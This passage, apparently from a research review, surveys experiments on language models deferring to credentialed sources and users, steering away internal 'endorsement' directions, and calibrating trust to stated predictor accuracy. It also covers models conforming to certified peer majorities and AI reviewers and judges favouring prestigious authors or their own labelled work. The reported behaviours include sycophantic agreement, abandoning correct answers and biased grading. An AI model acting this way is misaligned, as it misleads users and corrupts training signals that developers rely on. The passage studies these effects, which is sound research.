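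The source's note flipped 45% to 88% of previously correct answers in seven of the eight models. The table shows this flip rate for five models, along with how much each note raised the share of wrong answers on a shared set of 1,024 questions:

| Model | Correct answers flipped by the source | Rise in wrong answers: source | Rise in wrong answers: user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-4.20 | 87.5% | 79.6 points | 0.8 points |
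| GPT-OSS-20B | 65.4% | 79.3 points | 20.8 points |
| Gemma-4-26B | 62.9% | 78.1 points | 15.2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 44.7% | 34.5 points | −3.1 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 0.6% | −0.1 points | −1.4 points |

The other three models, all open, responded more evenly to the two notes. The user's note had 75% of the effect of the source's note in OLMo-3.1 and 85% in Qwen3.5, and the two notes had similar effects in OLMo-2.

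The notes differ in more than the speaker, since the user is only "pretty sure" and the user's claim is unverified. This probably matters, because all five open models flipped least often when a source suggested the answer and most often when the prompt called the source verified. In a later test, Kumar and Chopra attributed the same quoted claim to either "a verified expert source" or "the user". The source still had more influence, by 20 to 50 percentage points in the three models tested. Using the same claim makes the comparison closer, but only the source had a credential.

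### Separating the two tendencies inside a model

If both notes influenced the models through the same general tendency to agree, reducing deference to users should also reduce deference to sources. Kumar and Chopra tested this by changing the models' internal processing as they answered.

Each layer of a language model represents the text as a long list of numbers, called activations. Kumar and Chopra averaged these over many prompts in which a source endorsed a wrong answer, then subtracted the average for prompts with no endorsement. The result is a direction, which describes how the endorsement shifts the activations. They could then remove that shift while the model answered a question:

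**new activations = old activations − amount along the direction × direction**

If the activations were only two numbers, (3, 4), and the direction was (1, 0), removing it would leave (0, 4). Kumar and Chopra calculated one direction for sources and another for users. Removing each had these effects, in percentage points:

| Model | Direction removed | Change in agreement with a wrong source | Change in agreement with a wrong user |
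|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Source | −69.6 | −16.8 |
| Qwen3.5 | User | −10.8 | −41.6 |
| GPT-OSS | Source | −77.5 | +8.4 |
| GPT-OSS | User | −9.4 | −16.1 |
| OLMo-3.1 | Source | −64.3 | −37.2 |
| OLMo-3.1 | User | 0.0 | −33.8 |

In Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS, removing the source direction mostly affected deference to sources, and removing the user direction mostly affected agreement with users. In OLMo-3.1, removing the user direction also mostly affected agreement with users, but removing the source direction reduced that agreement just as much. The results were unclear in the other two open models. In OLMo-2, removing a direction for the model's general assistant persona reduced deference to sources about as much as removing the source direction did. In Gemma-4, the source direction had no reliable effect on answers.

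The separation is surprising because the two directions are so similar. Their cosine similarity was 0.90 to 0.99, so removing one from the other leaves only 14% to 44% of the other's length. Kumar and Chopra suggest that the large shared part represents whether there is an endorsement and the small remainder represents who gave it, but they present this as an interpretation.

### Would training against flattery help?

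Developers train models not to agree with users just to please them, but Kumar and Chopra infer that a model with this training could still defer to a misleading source. This is plausible because a model can learn to resist mistaken users from examples that contain no mistaken documents. The results for GPT-5.4 and Grok-4.20 are consistent with this, as both models largely ignored the user but often followed the source.

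But this evidence is indirect, because Kumar and Chopra trained no models and the companies' training may have differed in many other ways. Gemini-3.1-Pro resisted both notes, so a model can resist users without deferring to sources.

They also tried a standard method for steering a model away from flattery as it answers. It reduced agreement with wrong sources by 3 to 17 points, but agreement with wrong users by at most 2.8 points. Because the method barely reduced flattery, we can't tell from this test what happens to source deference when flattery falls. A direct test would train a model to resist mistaken users and measure both tendencies before and after.

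Removing deference to sources could also make a model less able to learn from correct ones. Kumar and Chopra removed a broader "authority" direction from Qwen3.5, and the model's agreement with wrong sources fell from 42.7% to 5.2%. They didn't test whether it could still learn from a correct source afterwards.

### Where the right answer might be lost

In *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy*, Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen (2026) gave three small models, with 8 or 9 billion parameters, medical licensing questions with a hint endorsing a wrong answer. They attributed the hint to a first-year medical student, a third-year student, a chief resident or a board-certified physician. Hints from more senior people had more influence, and the physician's hint reduced the models' accuracy to 15%, 29% and 34%.

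Joswin and colleagues then estimated which answer the model favoured at each layer. The hint made almost no difference until a particular layer, where the model began to favour the physician's answer over the right one. They also trained simple classifiers to identify the right answer from a model's activations on questions without the hint. In Gemma-2-9B, on questions where the physician changed the model's answer, the classifiers' accuracy fell from over 90% to about 5% after that layer, below the 25% expected from random guessing. They conclude that the model erases the right answer.

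A simpler possible explanation is that the classifiers learned to detect the answer the model was about to give, which was often correct when there was no hint. Their failure would then show that the model had settled on the physician's answer, not that it had lost information about the correct one. One of the paper's examples supports this explanation. Gemma-2-9B, reasoning step by step about a diabetic patient, worked out the correct laboratory values and then chose the physician's option, even though it contradicted them.

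The results also seem to conflict with Kumar and Chopra's. When Joswin and colleagues took the shift that a hint caused on one question and added it to the same question without the hint, the answer changed 63% to 82% of the time. Adding the average shift over all questions changed at most 7% of answers, whereas Kumar and Chopra's averaged directions often had large effects. One possible reason is that the medical hints pointed to different letters on different questions, so averaging may have cancelled out the part of the shift that identified a letter. The two groups also used different models and somewhat different interventions.

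Both experiments measure harm better than benefit. All the medical hints were wrong, so they can't show how much a correct hint from a physician would have helped.

### When the prompt states the source's accuracy

Following a verified source can be sensible even when it leads to an error. Suppose a model's own answer has a 75% chance of being right, and a source that is right 95% of the time endorses the only other plausible answer. The chance that the model's answer is right then falls to about 14%, so the model should switch, although it will sometimes lose a correct answer. Kumar and Chopra's flip rate counts only those losses, because it excludes questions the model first got wrong. Calling a source "verified" also doesn't establish how often it is right, so the flip rate can't show whether the models trusted it too much.

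The experiments in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* give a clearer standard by stating the source's accuracy. The prompt describes a predictor that is right with probability r on a four-option question and otherwise picks one of the three wrong options at random. If an option is right, the predictor names it with probability r. If it is wrong, the predictor names it with probability (1 − r) ÷ 3. Bayes' theorem therefore gives:

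**strength of the prediction = r ÷ ((1 − r) ÷ 3) = 3r ÷ (1 − r)**

At 25% accuracy, this is 0.25 ÷ 0.25 = 1, so the prediction should change nothing. At 5%, it is about 0.16, so the prediction counts against the option it names. The table compares this standard with how much two models, each with about 2 billion parameters, typically multiplied the odds on the predicted answer:

| Stated accuracy | Bayes' theorem | Gemma | Qwen |
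|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 5.6 | 7.4 |
| 5% | 0.16 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 25% | 1 | 4.9 | 14.8 |
| 75% | 9 | 5.4 | 27 |
| 95% | 57 | 6.8 | 54 |

Without the predictor, both models chose the predicted option 49% of the time. When the prompt included a predictor described as right 25% of the time, the same as chance, Gemma chose the predicted option 72% of the time and Qwen 85%. The predicted answer was in fact right on 41% of Gemma's questions and 44% of Qwen's, so choosing it wasn't always harmful.

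Gemma also underused good advice. It gave a predictor with 95% accuracy about an eighth of the weight it deserved, hardly more than it gave a useless one. Qwen gave the accurate predictor nearly the right weight, but it gave bad predictors even more weight than Gemma did.

Both models chose an answer less often when the prompt clearly directed them away from it, for example by saying that a professor thought the answer was not C. They were much worse at discounting endorsements from unreliable sources. A professor's endorsement multiplied the odds of choosing an answer by about 47 in Qwen and 31 in Gemma, while a dog's endorsement multiplied them by about 11 and 8. Even an endorsement from "a malicious actor trying to mislead you" multiplied them by about 1.5. When the endorsement came in a retrieved excerpt, a warning not to rely on it reduced its influence but didn't remove it.

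These models are tiny, and stronger ones may do better. When Shao and colleagues stated how often reports were right, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol gave almost exactly the correct probability. But those models were asked to calculate a probability, and a model may not do the same calculation when it is answering a question.

All these results come from changing prompts, but the paper also includes a training experiment that shows one way such misplaced trust could arise. A very small model learned to answer artificial questions with four options, using reports from two sources. The strong source was right about 48% of the time, and the weak one was no better than chance. Training then rewarded the model for choosing the reported answer, whichever source had given it. Afterwards, the model moved substantially towards the weak source's answers and even more towards the strong source's. Rewarding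 agreement can therefore teach a model to trust a useless source, but there is no evidence that Qwen and Gemma learned their misplaced trust this way.

### Separating disagreement from the expert label

When an expert disagrees with a model, both the disagreement and the expert's credential can influence the model's answer. Tang and Lin (2026), in *When Expert Disagreement Hurts*, separate the two effects by using an anonymous source as a control, much as Choi and colleagues hid who was speaking in a debate.

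Five models answered 1,989 yes-or-no questions about medicine, science and law. Each question came with an excerpt that should settle the answer. The models then reconsidered their first answers in three conditions: alone, after another assistant gave the opposite answer, and after an assistant specialised in the subject did so. Neither assistant gave a reason. For each condition, the table shows the percentage of right answers abandoned, followed by the percentage of wrong answers corrected:

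| Model | Alone | Anonymous disagreement | Expert disagreement | Change in accuracy with the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.8, 7.7 | 10.0, 21.6 | 16.9, 28.2 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 5.7, 5.2 | 22.0, 16.1 | 23.3, 26.1 | −16.1 points |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 5.1, 9.4 | 12.6, 20.2 | 10.2, 22.6 | −6.8 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.8, 39.2 | 10.1, 57.7 | 15.5, 62.0 | −2.3 points |
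| Mistral-7B | 2.7, 16.7 | 8.0, 48.8 | 11.4, 65.6 | −1.9 points |

Anonymous disagreement made GPT-4o-mini abandon right answers 7.2 points more often, and the expert label added another 6.9 points. For Claude Sonnet 4, almost all of this increase came from the disagreement itself. The label added only 1.3 points, but it raised the rate of correcting wrong answers by 10 points. Compared with anonymous disagreement, the label's effect on overall accuracy ranged from a 5.2-point loss for GPT-4o-mini to a 2.4-point gain for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

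On a yes-or-no question, anyone who contradicts a wrong answer must be right. The table therefore shows that all five models followed a correct expert more often than a wrong one. Their accuracy still fell because they started with far more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-4o-mini was right 87% of the time at first. It changed 16.9% of its right answers, which lowered its accuracy by 14.7 points, and corrected 28.2% of its wrong answers, which raised it by only 3.7.

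Tang and Lin derive a general rule from this. Reconsidering raises accuracy only if:

**rate of correcting wrong answers ÷ rate of abandoning right ones > share right at first ÷ share wrong at first**

For GPT-4o-mini, the left side is 1.7 and the right side is 6.7.

The experiment makes experts look worse than they usually are, because its expert always disagrees. An expert who contradicts every answer from a model that is right 87% of the time will be wrong 87% of the time. Real experts would usually agree with such a model. An expert who is right 90% of the time and makes mistakes independently of GPT-4o-mini would contradict a right answer on 8.7% of questions and a wrong one on 11.7%. At the rates in the table, and if agreement changes nothing, the model would lose 1.5 points of accuracy from the first group and gain 3.3 from the second, for a net gain of 1.8. The net gain would be 1.7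 points if the expert were anonymous, so the label would make almost no difference.

### The same argument with and without the label

In the main test, Tang and Lin padded the prompts with different amounts of filler text, so the expert label wasn't the only difference. They also ran a more controlled test in which the anonymous and expert assistants gave the same two-sentence argument and only the description of the source changed. The label made GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash change their first answers 4.4 to 5.6 points more often. Accuracy fell by 2.8 to 4.8 points, but only GPT-4o-mini's drop was clearly more than chance. Across four newer models, the label made them change their answers 2 points more often on average.

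Newer models also differed in the main kind of test, where the assistant gave no argument. On a smaller set of 250 questions, the label raised GPT-5.6-terra's rate of abandoning right answers from 5.8% to 12.6%. Claude Opus 4.8 changed only seven answers after the expert disagreed, four of them from wrong to right.

The models did respond to information about reliability. When the prompt added that the expert "may be wrong", Claude Sonnet 4 changed 1.4% of its answers, compared with 7.8% without this warning. Saying that the expert had answered similar questions correctly raised the figure to 8.8%.

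When the expert gave no argument, telling models to change an answer only if the excerpt supported the change reduced harmful changes from 171 to 76 across three models, while useful corrections rose from 39 to 45. The instruction helped less when the expert gave an argument, since a model told to rely on the content can still misjudge a bad argument. Claude Sonnet 4's rate of moving to a wrong answer fell from 24.7% to 20.2%, and the other models showed no clear improvement.

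### Credentials in groups of agents

A credential can also add to the influence of a majority. In Soffer and colleagues' experiments, models followed a wrong majority of unlabelled peers 13.3% of the time and a wrong majority from their own group 16.7% of the time. When the prompt also said that the model's own group had been trained or audited for safety and that outsiders had not, models followed their group's wrong majority 23.5% of the time. The group label and credential together thus added about 10 points, three times as much as the group label alone. Models followed a wrong majority of outsiders, who lacked the credential, only about 3% of the time.

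Some of this effect comes from a model belonging to the same group as its peers. When the prompt gave the peers' credentials but not the models' own, the models followed a certified majority 19.6% of the time and an uncertified one 6.2% of the time.

A safety audit is weak evidence of whether a system can answer a science question or compare the lengths of lines, the tasks used here. The peers gave no reasons for their answers, so the models could judge them only by the audit and their own knowledge. That knowledge should have been enough, because each model was tested only on questions it had already answered correctly alone.

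The models followed the certified majority's wrong answer more often when one of the seven peers gave the right answer but lacked the credential (35.8% of the time, up from 23.5%). A correct peer with the credential made no detectable difference. The models seem to have treated the uncertified peer's disagreement as a further reason to trust the majority.

Soffer and colleagues tested credentials only on models that answered without reasoning first. Step-by-step reasoning halved conformity to unlabelled peers, so it might also weaken the effect of credentials. But it may also make models reject good advice. Soffer and colleagues cite Qu, Fu and Hu (2026), who found that reasoning made models less likely to accept a correct consensus.

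### Group labels against observed behaviour

A label may matter less once agents have seen how others behave. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) put agents into groups with arbitrary names and had them share points for ten rounds. Each agent then divided ten points between a member of its own group and an outsider. There is no correct way to share points, so the experiment measures favouritism rather than accuracy. Chen tested 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models, changing only their prompts.

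When GPT-4.1-mini lost nothing by giving, the group label alone made it favour its own group by 6.2 points, and the ten rounds of history added almost nothing. When it could keep points for itself, the label's effect fell to 1.8 points and the history added 3.8. Results based only on labels may therefore overstate how much labels matter when a decision involves giving something up.

The agents mostly copied what they had seen. When Chen gave them an invented history in which their own group favoured outsiders, all 15 OpenAI models favoured outsiders too. GPT-6 Astra split its points evenly in almost every ordinary game, but favoured its own group by 5.6 points after reading a history in which each group had favoured itself.

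Chen also tested whether agents relied more on a person's record or on their group. In the history the agents saw, each group favoured its own members, but one member of the agent's group had been stingy to the agent and one outsider had been generous. The 11 stronger OpenAI models gave more to the generous outsider, while the four smallest favoured the stingy member of their own group. The final choice showed the candidates' names but not their groups, though agents could look up the groups in the history. When Chen displayed the groups as well, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 went back to slightly favouring the member of their own group, despite the personal records.

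When Chen hid the group labels and gave familiar candidates new aliases, the agents could no longer connect the candidates with their past behaviour, so favouritism fell to about zero in 14 of the 15 OpenAI models.

A good record can also mislead. Epistemic Context Learning showed that models sometimes accepted wrong answers from a usually reliable peer. Soffer and colleagues gave their models no history, and Chen's task had no right answers, so it is still unclear whether a record of correct answers would protect a model from a majority that has a safety credential but is wrong.

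## Grading with names hidden and names shown

A name that changes a grade can have a more lasting effect than a credential that changes one answer to a prompt, because developers train models on grades. In reinforcement learning, for example, the reward can be a grade from a person or from an AI judge, a language model that scores other models' work.

A name affects what the model learns only if it raises some grades more than others. Suppose a model writes eight answers to a question, and a judge that favours this model adds half a point to each. The ranking stays the same, so the model learns what it would have learned without the extra points. But if four answers come from another model and the judge adds half a point only to those, training rewards whatever the four have in common, such as their style or length. A judge may also give credit for famous names inside an answer, and the model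 can then learn to mention such names whether or not they support its claims.

Scientific journals and conferences have tested the effect of names on grades for decades. Experiments with AI graders are newer, and all those described here changed only the graders' prompts, not their training.

### Trials with human reviewers

Reviewers of a scientific paper see the authors' names in single-blind review but not in double-blind review. *The Effects of Double-Blind versus Single-Blind Reviewing* (Blank, 1991) reports an experiment in which the *American Economic Review* randomly assigned 1,498 papers to one system or the other. Reviewers who couldn't see the names were more critical, and the journal accepted fewer of the papers they reviewed.

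Prestige alone doesn't explain this result, since authors at top-ranked universities did about as well with names hidden as with names shown, and so did authors at low-ranked ones. Authors at mid-ranked universities did better when reviewers could see their names, as did foreign authors and those outside academia. The journal then adopted double-blind review. Its editor, quoted by Laband in *Does the 'blindness' of peer review influence manuscript selection efficiency?*, believed Blank's findings had persuaded the board. In 2011 the American Economic Association dropped double-blind review for all its journals. The association said search engines had made it less effective, in a statement quoted by Robeyns (2011) in *Should the American Economic Review drop double-anonymous review?*

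Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin (2017), in *Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017*, randomly split the reviewers of a computer science conference into two groups and showed authors' names and institutions to only one group. Every paper went to two reviewers from each group. Seeing this information multiplied the odds of a favourable review by 1.63 for papers with a famous author, 1.58 for papers from a top university and 2.10 for papers from a top company. If blind reviewers would recommend 30% of the papers in each category, these figures imply that reviewers who saw the names and institutions would recommend 41% of papers with a famous author and 47% of papers from a top company.

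The reviewers in this trial also had some say in which papers they read. Those who saw the names asked for 22% fewer papers and were more likely to ask for papers from top institutions. Some may have chosen a paper because they already admired the author's work, so showing the names could have raised grades partly by changing who graded each paper.

Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022), in *Nobel and novice*, avoided this problem. They used a single finance paper by Vernon Smith, a Nobel laureate in economics, and Sabiou Inoua, an early-career researcher at the same university. A journal sent out 3,299 invitations to review it. In the main comparison, the invitation named no author, and the manuscript then named only Smith, only Inoua or nobody. The 313 reviewers in this comparison made these recommendations:

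| Name on the manuscript | Reject | Major revision | Minor revision | Accept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith (laureate) | 22.5% | 18.6% | 38.2% | 20.6% |
| None | 48.2% | 28.2% | 21.8% | 1.8% |
| Inoua (newcomer) | 65.3% | 24.8% | 7.9% | 2.0% |

Compared with no name, Smith's name multiplied the odds of avoiding a "reject" recommendation by 3.2, and Inoua's name halved them. Reviewers also agreed most that the data supported the paper's conclusions when they saw Smith's name, and least when they saw Inoua's, even though they could largely settle that question by reading the paper.

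Other reviewers saw an author's name in the invitation. Those who agreed to review a paper by Inoua were milder than those who had accepted an anonymous invitation. This reduced the penalty enough that Inoua's results were no longer clearly worse than the anonymous paper's. An AI judge that cannot decline papers would not give newcomers this protection.

Experiments of this kind need a comparison group, because reviewers often disagree. Tomkins and colleagues describe an older experiment by Peters and Ceci, who resubmitted 12 published papers to the same journals under invented names from obscure institutions. The journals recognised three and rejected eight of the other nine. But nobody resubmitted the papers under the real names, so it's unclear how many would have been rejected anyway. When a large AI conference sent some papers to two separate committees, the results suggested that a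 new committee would accept only 38–64% of the papers accepted the first time.

The effect of status also varies between settings. *The present and future of peer review*, a survey of the research, describes biases in reviewing as highly sensitive to context. Another study, *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review of abstracts*, looked for an effect of status and found only weak evidence of one.

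### Votes on online comments

Scientific reviewers usually see an author's real name, but people on social media often see only a username. In *Identity effects in social media* (2023), Taylor, Muchnik and colleagues ran an 89-week experiment on a news site similar to Reddit. The site randomly showed or hid the commenter's username for each viewer and each comment. The data covered more than 6,400 viewers and nearly 350,000 comments.

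Commenters with a good reputation got more upvotes when their usernames were shown, and those with a poor reputation got fewer. Viewers also tended to upvote people who had upvoted them before. They voted faster when they could see who had written a comment, which suggests they spent less time on the content.

*New research on identity cues in social media* (2022), a press release from MIT, attributes up to 61% of the variation in voting to identity. In the paper's more careful abstract, Taylor and colleagues give a range of 28% to 61% for the share of variation associated with a commenter's output, reputation and exchange of votes with the viewer. Chand, Weiß and Gutzeit (2024), in *A Comment on Identity Effects in Social Media*, reanalysed the data on commenters' output and generally found stronger statistical support for the original claims.

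A username works as a pseudonym with a track record, but the record here consists of earlier votes, and viewers could see the username when they cast many of them. A few lucky early votes can therefore bring more votes later, regardless of the comments' quality. A record of correct answers, as in Epistemic Context Learning, has no such loop, because the name doesn't affect whether an answer is correct. Taylor and colleagues found in simulations that the site could rank comments better if it also counted votes from viewers who couldn't see the username.

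### AI reviewers

In *Justice in Judgment* (2025), Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues had nine language models review 252 papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Each prompt contained a paper and one invented author, and the researchers changed one detail about the author at a time. To test the effect of affiliation, they attributed each paper to eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities, then compared the ratings for every pair.

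They recorded both the whole-number rating the model gave and an average of the possible ratings, weighted by the probability the model assigned to each. For example, a model that gives 6 a probability of 90% and 8 a probability of 10% has an average of 6.20. If a better university moves the probabilities to 88% and 12%, the average rises to 6.24, but the model still answers "6".

The table shows how often each kind of university received the higher rating, for papers that ICLR had accepted. The remaining comparisons were ties.

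| Model | Whole-number rating: higher-ranked, lower-ranked | Weighted average: higher-ranked, lower-ranked |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 1.7%, 1.1% | 56.8%, 27.7% |
| Ministral 8B | 4.3%, 1.5% | 68.6%, 26.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 15.3%, 6.2% | – |
| QwQ 32B | 22.7%, 9.8% | 49.8%, 29.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite | 25.2%, 7.4% | – |

Macharla Vasu and colleagues interpret the weighted averages as a sign of bias that later training has masked. The direction is consistent, but these percentages count a difference of 0.01 points the same as a difference of two points. A model could favour higher-ranked universities in 57% of comparisons and hardly ever change a decision. However, QwQ 32B moved 21.4% of rejected papers above the acceptance threshold when they came from a higher-ranked university and 17.5% when they came from a lower-ranked one.

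The models also gave higher ratings to senior researchers than to undergraduates, and to authors with 100 publications in top venues than to those with none. Gender had smaller effects, which differed between models. Some reviews mentioned the university. One review included the line "The authors are from CMU, so that's a good sign", while Gemini treated an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a sign of possible "resource constraints".

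*Prestige over merit* (Howell, Wang and colleagues, 2026; first posted September 2025) tested only GPT-4o-mini but also included a condition with no author. The model judged ten published papers under 40 invented names, each paired with Harvard, Stanford or one of two less prestigious public universities nearby. Less prestigious universities lowered quality scores by about 1% when the model acted as an editor and 0.6% when it acted as a reviewer. They also raised the reviewer's rate of recommending rejection by half a percentage point, from an average of 6.7%.

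Showing an author lowered the rejection rate by 1.7 points, more than the difference between universities. If the two effects add up, even an author from a less prestigious university led to fewer rejections than no author. The blind version may therefore not be a neutral baseline, just as some models judged a table less favorably when it was labeled "No source available". But Howell and colleagues collected only 500 blind responses to each prompt, against 80,000 with names, so 1.7 points is only eight or nine rejections.

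Newer models show the same tendency. Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, gave five of them 600 submissions to ICLR 2026, each with either no author line or one of three author descriptions. The lowest described "a less established researcher with limited prior publications", and the highest a well-known senior researcher with over 100,000 citations. Four of the five models rated papers 0.2 to 0.6 points higher on average with the highest description than with the lowest, including Claude Opus 5 at 0.5 points. The exception was GPT-5.6 Sol. The scale runs from 0 to 10 in steps of two, so the average would rise by 0.5 if a quarter of the papers moved up one step.

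The gap averaged 0.39 points when the models saw only the abstract and 0.32 when they also saw the introduction. It stayed at 0.32 when they saw the whole main text, although a reviewer who has read more of a paper should rely less on its author's reputation. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the study also gives an average of 0.18 for what appears to be the same setting as one of the 0.32 figures.

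### AI judges and author labels

AI judges also grade material that has no correct answer. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, Germani and Spitale (2025) had four models rate how much they agreed with 4,800 statements on 24 social and political topics. Each model rated every statement once with no source and once with each of nine sources, including a person from China, a person from France and each of the four models, for a total of 192,000 ratings.

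When no source was given, each judge's average agreement with each model's statements was above 90%. Attributing statements to a person from China lowered agreement in all four models, most in DeepSeek Reasoner, a Chinese model. DeepSeek's average fell by 6 points overall and by 24 points on international politics. In one case, it rated its agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when the source was "a person from China".

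DeepSeek reasoned that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, so it was judging whether the statement suited the speaker, which has little to do with whether the speaker is reliable. An unexpected statement can even be stronger evidence, as with the tobacco executive's admission.

Labels that name a model can bring in that model's reputation. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write ten short blog posts. The three models then chose the best post on each topic, with no labels, true labels or false ones. The table shows how often each judge chose its own post:

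| Judge | No label | True label | False label |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 50% | 45% | 26% (as Gemini) |
| Claude | 47% | 60% | 18% (as Gemini) |
| Gemini | 45% | 11% | 51% (as Claude) |

Gemini chose its own posts far less often when they were labelled correctly, and most often when they were labelled as Claude's. This looks more like a response to the two models' reputations than favouritism towards its own work. The labels changed the judges' detailed scores for coherence, informativeness and conciseness by at most 12 percentage points, but changed their votes by up to 50. With only 30 posts, these figures are rough estimates.

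### Own work and other models' work

AI judges often give their own work higher grades, possibly because the work is better, because they recognise its style or because they know they wrote it. To separate these causes, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, had models grade selections instead of writing. Ten models each chose 20 ingredients for a story from the same list of 200 ready-made sentences, and did this 30 times, so no selection had a style of its own. The models then graded all 300 selections from 1 to 7.

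Without labels, seven of the ten judges gave their own selections higher average grades. Kimi K2.6 favoured its own by 1.09 points, but nearly every other judge also rated Kimi's selections highly. After Chae and colleagues statistically adjusted for how good each model's selections were and how strict each judge was, an advantage of 0.18 points remained across all ten judges. It disappeared when they left out two judges that gave almost everything the same grades, and it was no longer significant in another analysis that kept all ten.

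This result may not carry over to ordinary answers. A simple classifier correctly identified the model behind a selection 51% of the time, against 10% by chance, but the judges may not have recognised their own choices. A judge that recognises its own style could still favour it.

In a second experiment, Chae and colleagues paired selections that a judge had graded almost equally and labelled each as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model". These were the average grades:

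| Who made the selection | Labelled as the judge's own | Labelled as another model's |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed grades by about 0.43 points, and the real author made almost no difference. Most judges raised the grades of work labelled as their own and lowered the grades of work labelled as another model's. For Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, only the increase was reliable, and for GPT-5.5, only the decrease was. In a smaller test with research proposals, the "own" label raised overall grades by 0.2 points on a ten-point scale but lowered grades for feasibility.

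A label like this doesn't always shift a model's judgment in the same direction. In Germani and Spitale's experiment, three of the four models agreed less with statements when told they had written the statements themselves. In Choi and colleagues' debates, labels usually pushed models away from their own answers and towards a peer's. A developer therefore can't correct for the label by subtracting a fixed amount from every grade.

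AI judges sometimes resist labels better than people do. Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026), in *Label Over Logic?*, asked 505 people to rate the logic of news comments from 1 to 5. Half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a false choice between two options. People rated these comments 2.40 with no label, 2.53 when they were labeled as written by AI, and 3.35 when they were labeled as written by a human. Labels made little difference to the ratings of comments without a fallacy.

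GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments, and their ratings did not clearly differ between any two labels. This may be because the models could find the fallacy in the text, although the people could have done so too. The labels described only how far a person or an AI had been involved in the writing, so a judge that ignores them may still respond to the name of a famous university or a rival model.

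### If prestige predicts quality

If famous authors write better papers on average, a reviewer has some reason to consider their names. Howell and colleagues argue that this defence doesn't apply to their own experiment, because the text was identical in every condition and so the university couldn't provide any information about the work.

This is true from the researchers' point of view, because they assigned the universities at random. But a reviewer doesn't know that, and can't judge a paper perfectly from its text. In the standard statistical model, where both quality and reading errors follow a bell curve, the best estimate combines the reviewer's own reading with the average for that kind of author. Two copies of the same text should then receive slightly different grades:

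**proper gap between names = difference in average quality × error² ÷ (error² + spread²)**

The "error" is how far a reviewer's reading typically misses a paper's true quality, and the "spread" is how much quality varies among authors of the same kind. Suppose papers from famous universities are one point better on average and the spread is one point:

| Typical reading error | Proper gap for the same text |
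|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 1 point | 0.5 points |
| 2 points | 0.8 points |

As with a label swap, changing only the name shows that the name caused a gap in grades, but not whether the gap is too large. Judging its size takes separate evidence about average quality and reading errors. The 0.5-point gap in Claude Opus 5's grades could be too large, too small or about right for papers by such authors. An experiment can still reveal some mistakes. For example, the gap should shrink when reviewers see more of the paper, but it barely did in Zhao and colleagues' test.

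A better test of the objection is whether grades given with names predict later success more accurately. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, 530 conference submissions were graded both with names hidden and with names shown. The two sets of grades were about equally good at predicting eventual publication and, for some of the submissions, poster quality. Neither predicted the quality of talks. Some of the journals that later published the work may also have shown reviewers the authors' names. That should have favoured the grades given with names, but those grades still had no clear advantage.

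Zhao and colleagues also studied the human reviews of ICLR 2026 submissions. The conference hides authors' names, but reviewers could look up who wrote papers already posted online. Ratings rose with the reputation of the authors' institutions, by 0.071 points per step on a ten-step scale for papers already online and by 0.050 for the others. The relationship was therefore about 70% as strong when reviewers had no easy way to find the names. Well-known authors may have written better papers, or reviewers may have guessed who they were.

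The remaining difference adds up to at most 0.19 points between the top and bottom of the scale. Because the study was observational and authors who posted early came from more prestigious institutions, Zhao and colleagues treat the difference as an upper limit on the effect of visible names. But many reviewers may never have looked for the online version, which would make the effect of seeing a name larger than this difference.

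Prestige can also get too much weight even when it predicts quality. *The status-reversal heuristic* (2019), a blog post on a statistics site, suggests that this may be common and that ignoring status may therefore improve judgments. When Howell and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-nano to invent 8,000 academic CVs, it gave tenure far more often to people at prestigious universities. In reality, tenure is more common at institutions that do less research. GPT-4.1-nano wasn't the model that reviewed the papers, so this shows only that a related model has mistaken beliefs about prestige.

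Training gives another reason to hide names, even informative ones. If a judge gives a better-known model extra credit for a mediocre answer, training rewards the features of that answer, including its faults. If the better-known model usually writes better answers, the extra credit may help another model learn its good habits, but it would also reward irrelevant ones. A grade based on the content alone is more likely to separate the two.

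### Blind grading in practice

Chatbot Arena, a public website for comparing AI models, opened in 2023 and ranked them by blind votes. A visitor asks a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one before seeing their names. The site converts the votes into ratings. A 400-point lead means the odds are 10 to 1 that people will prefer the higher-rated model's answer. On this scale, if seeing a famous name raised a model's share of votes against an equal rival from 50% to 55%, the model would gain about 35 points without writing better answers.

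In *Understanding Bias in Peer Review*, Tomkins and Heavlin (2017) mention that hiding names from human reviewers makes extra work for organisers and leaves fewer chances to spot conflicts of interest. Blinding can also fail. Reviewers sometimes recognise authors without seeing their names, and in November 2025 a software fault at OpenReview, which handles reviewing for many AI conferences, exposed the identities of authors and reviewers.

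Howell and colleagues point out that hiding names from an AI judge is easier, because it sees only the text it receives. Software can remove the author line and let developers check the result. The same software could keep the names in a separate record and use that record to stop a model from grading its own work. They expect this to be more reliable than telling the judge to be fair, and cite studies in which such instructions had unstable or superficial effects.

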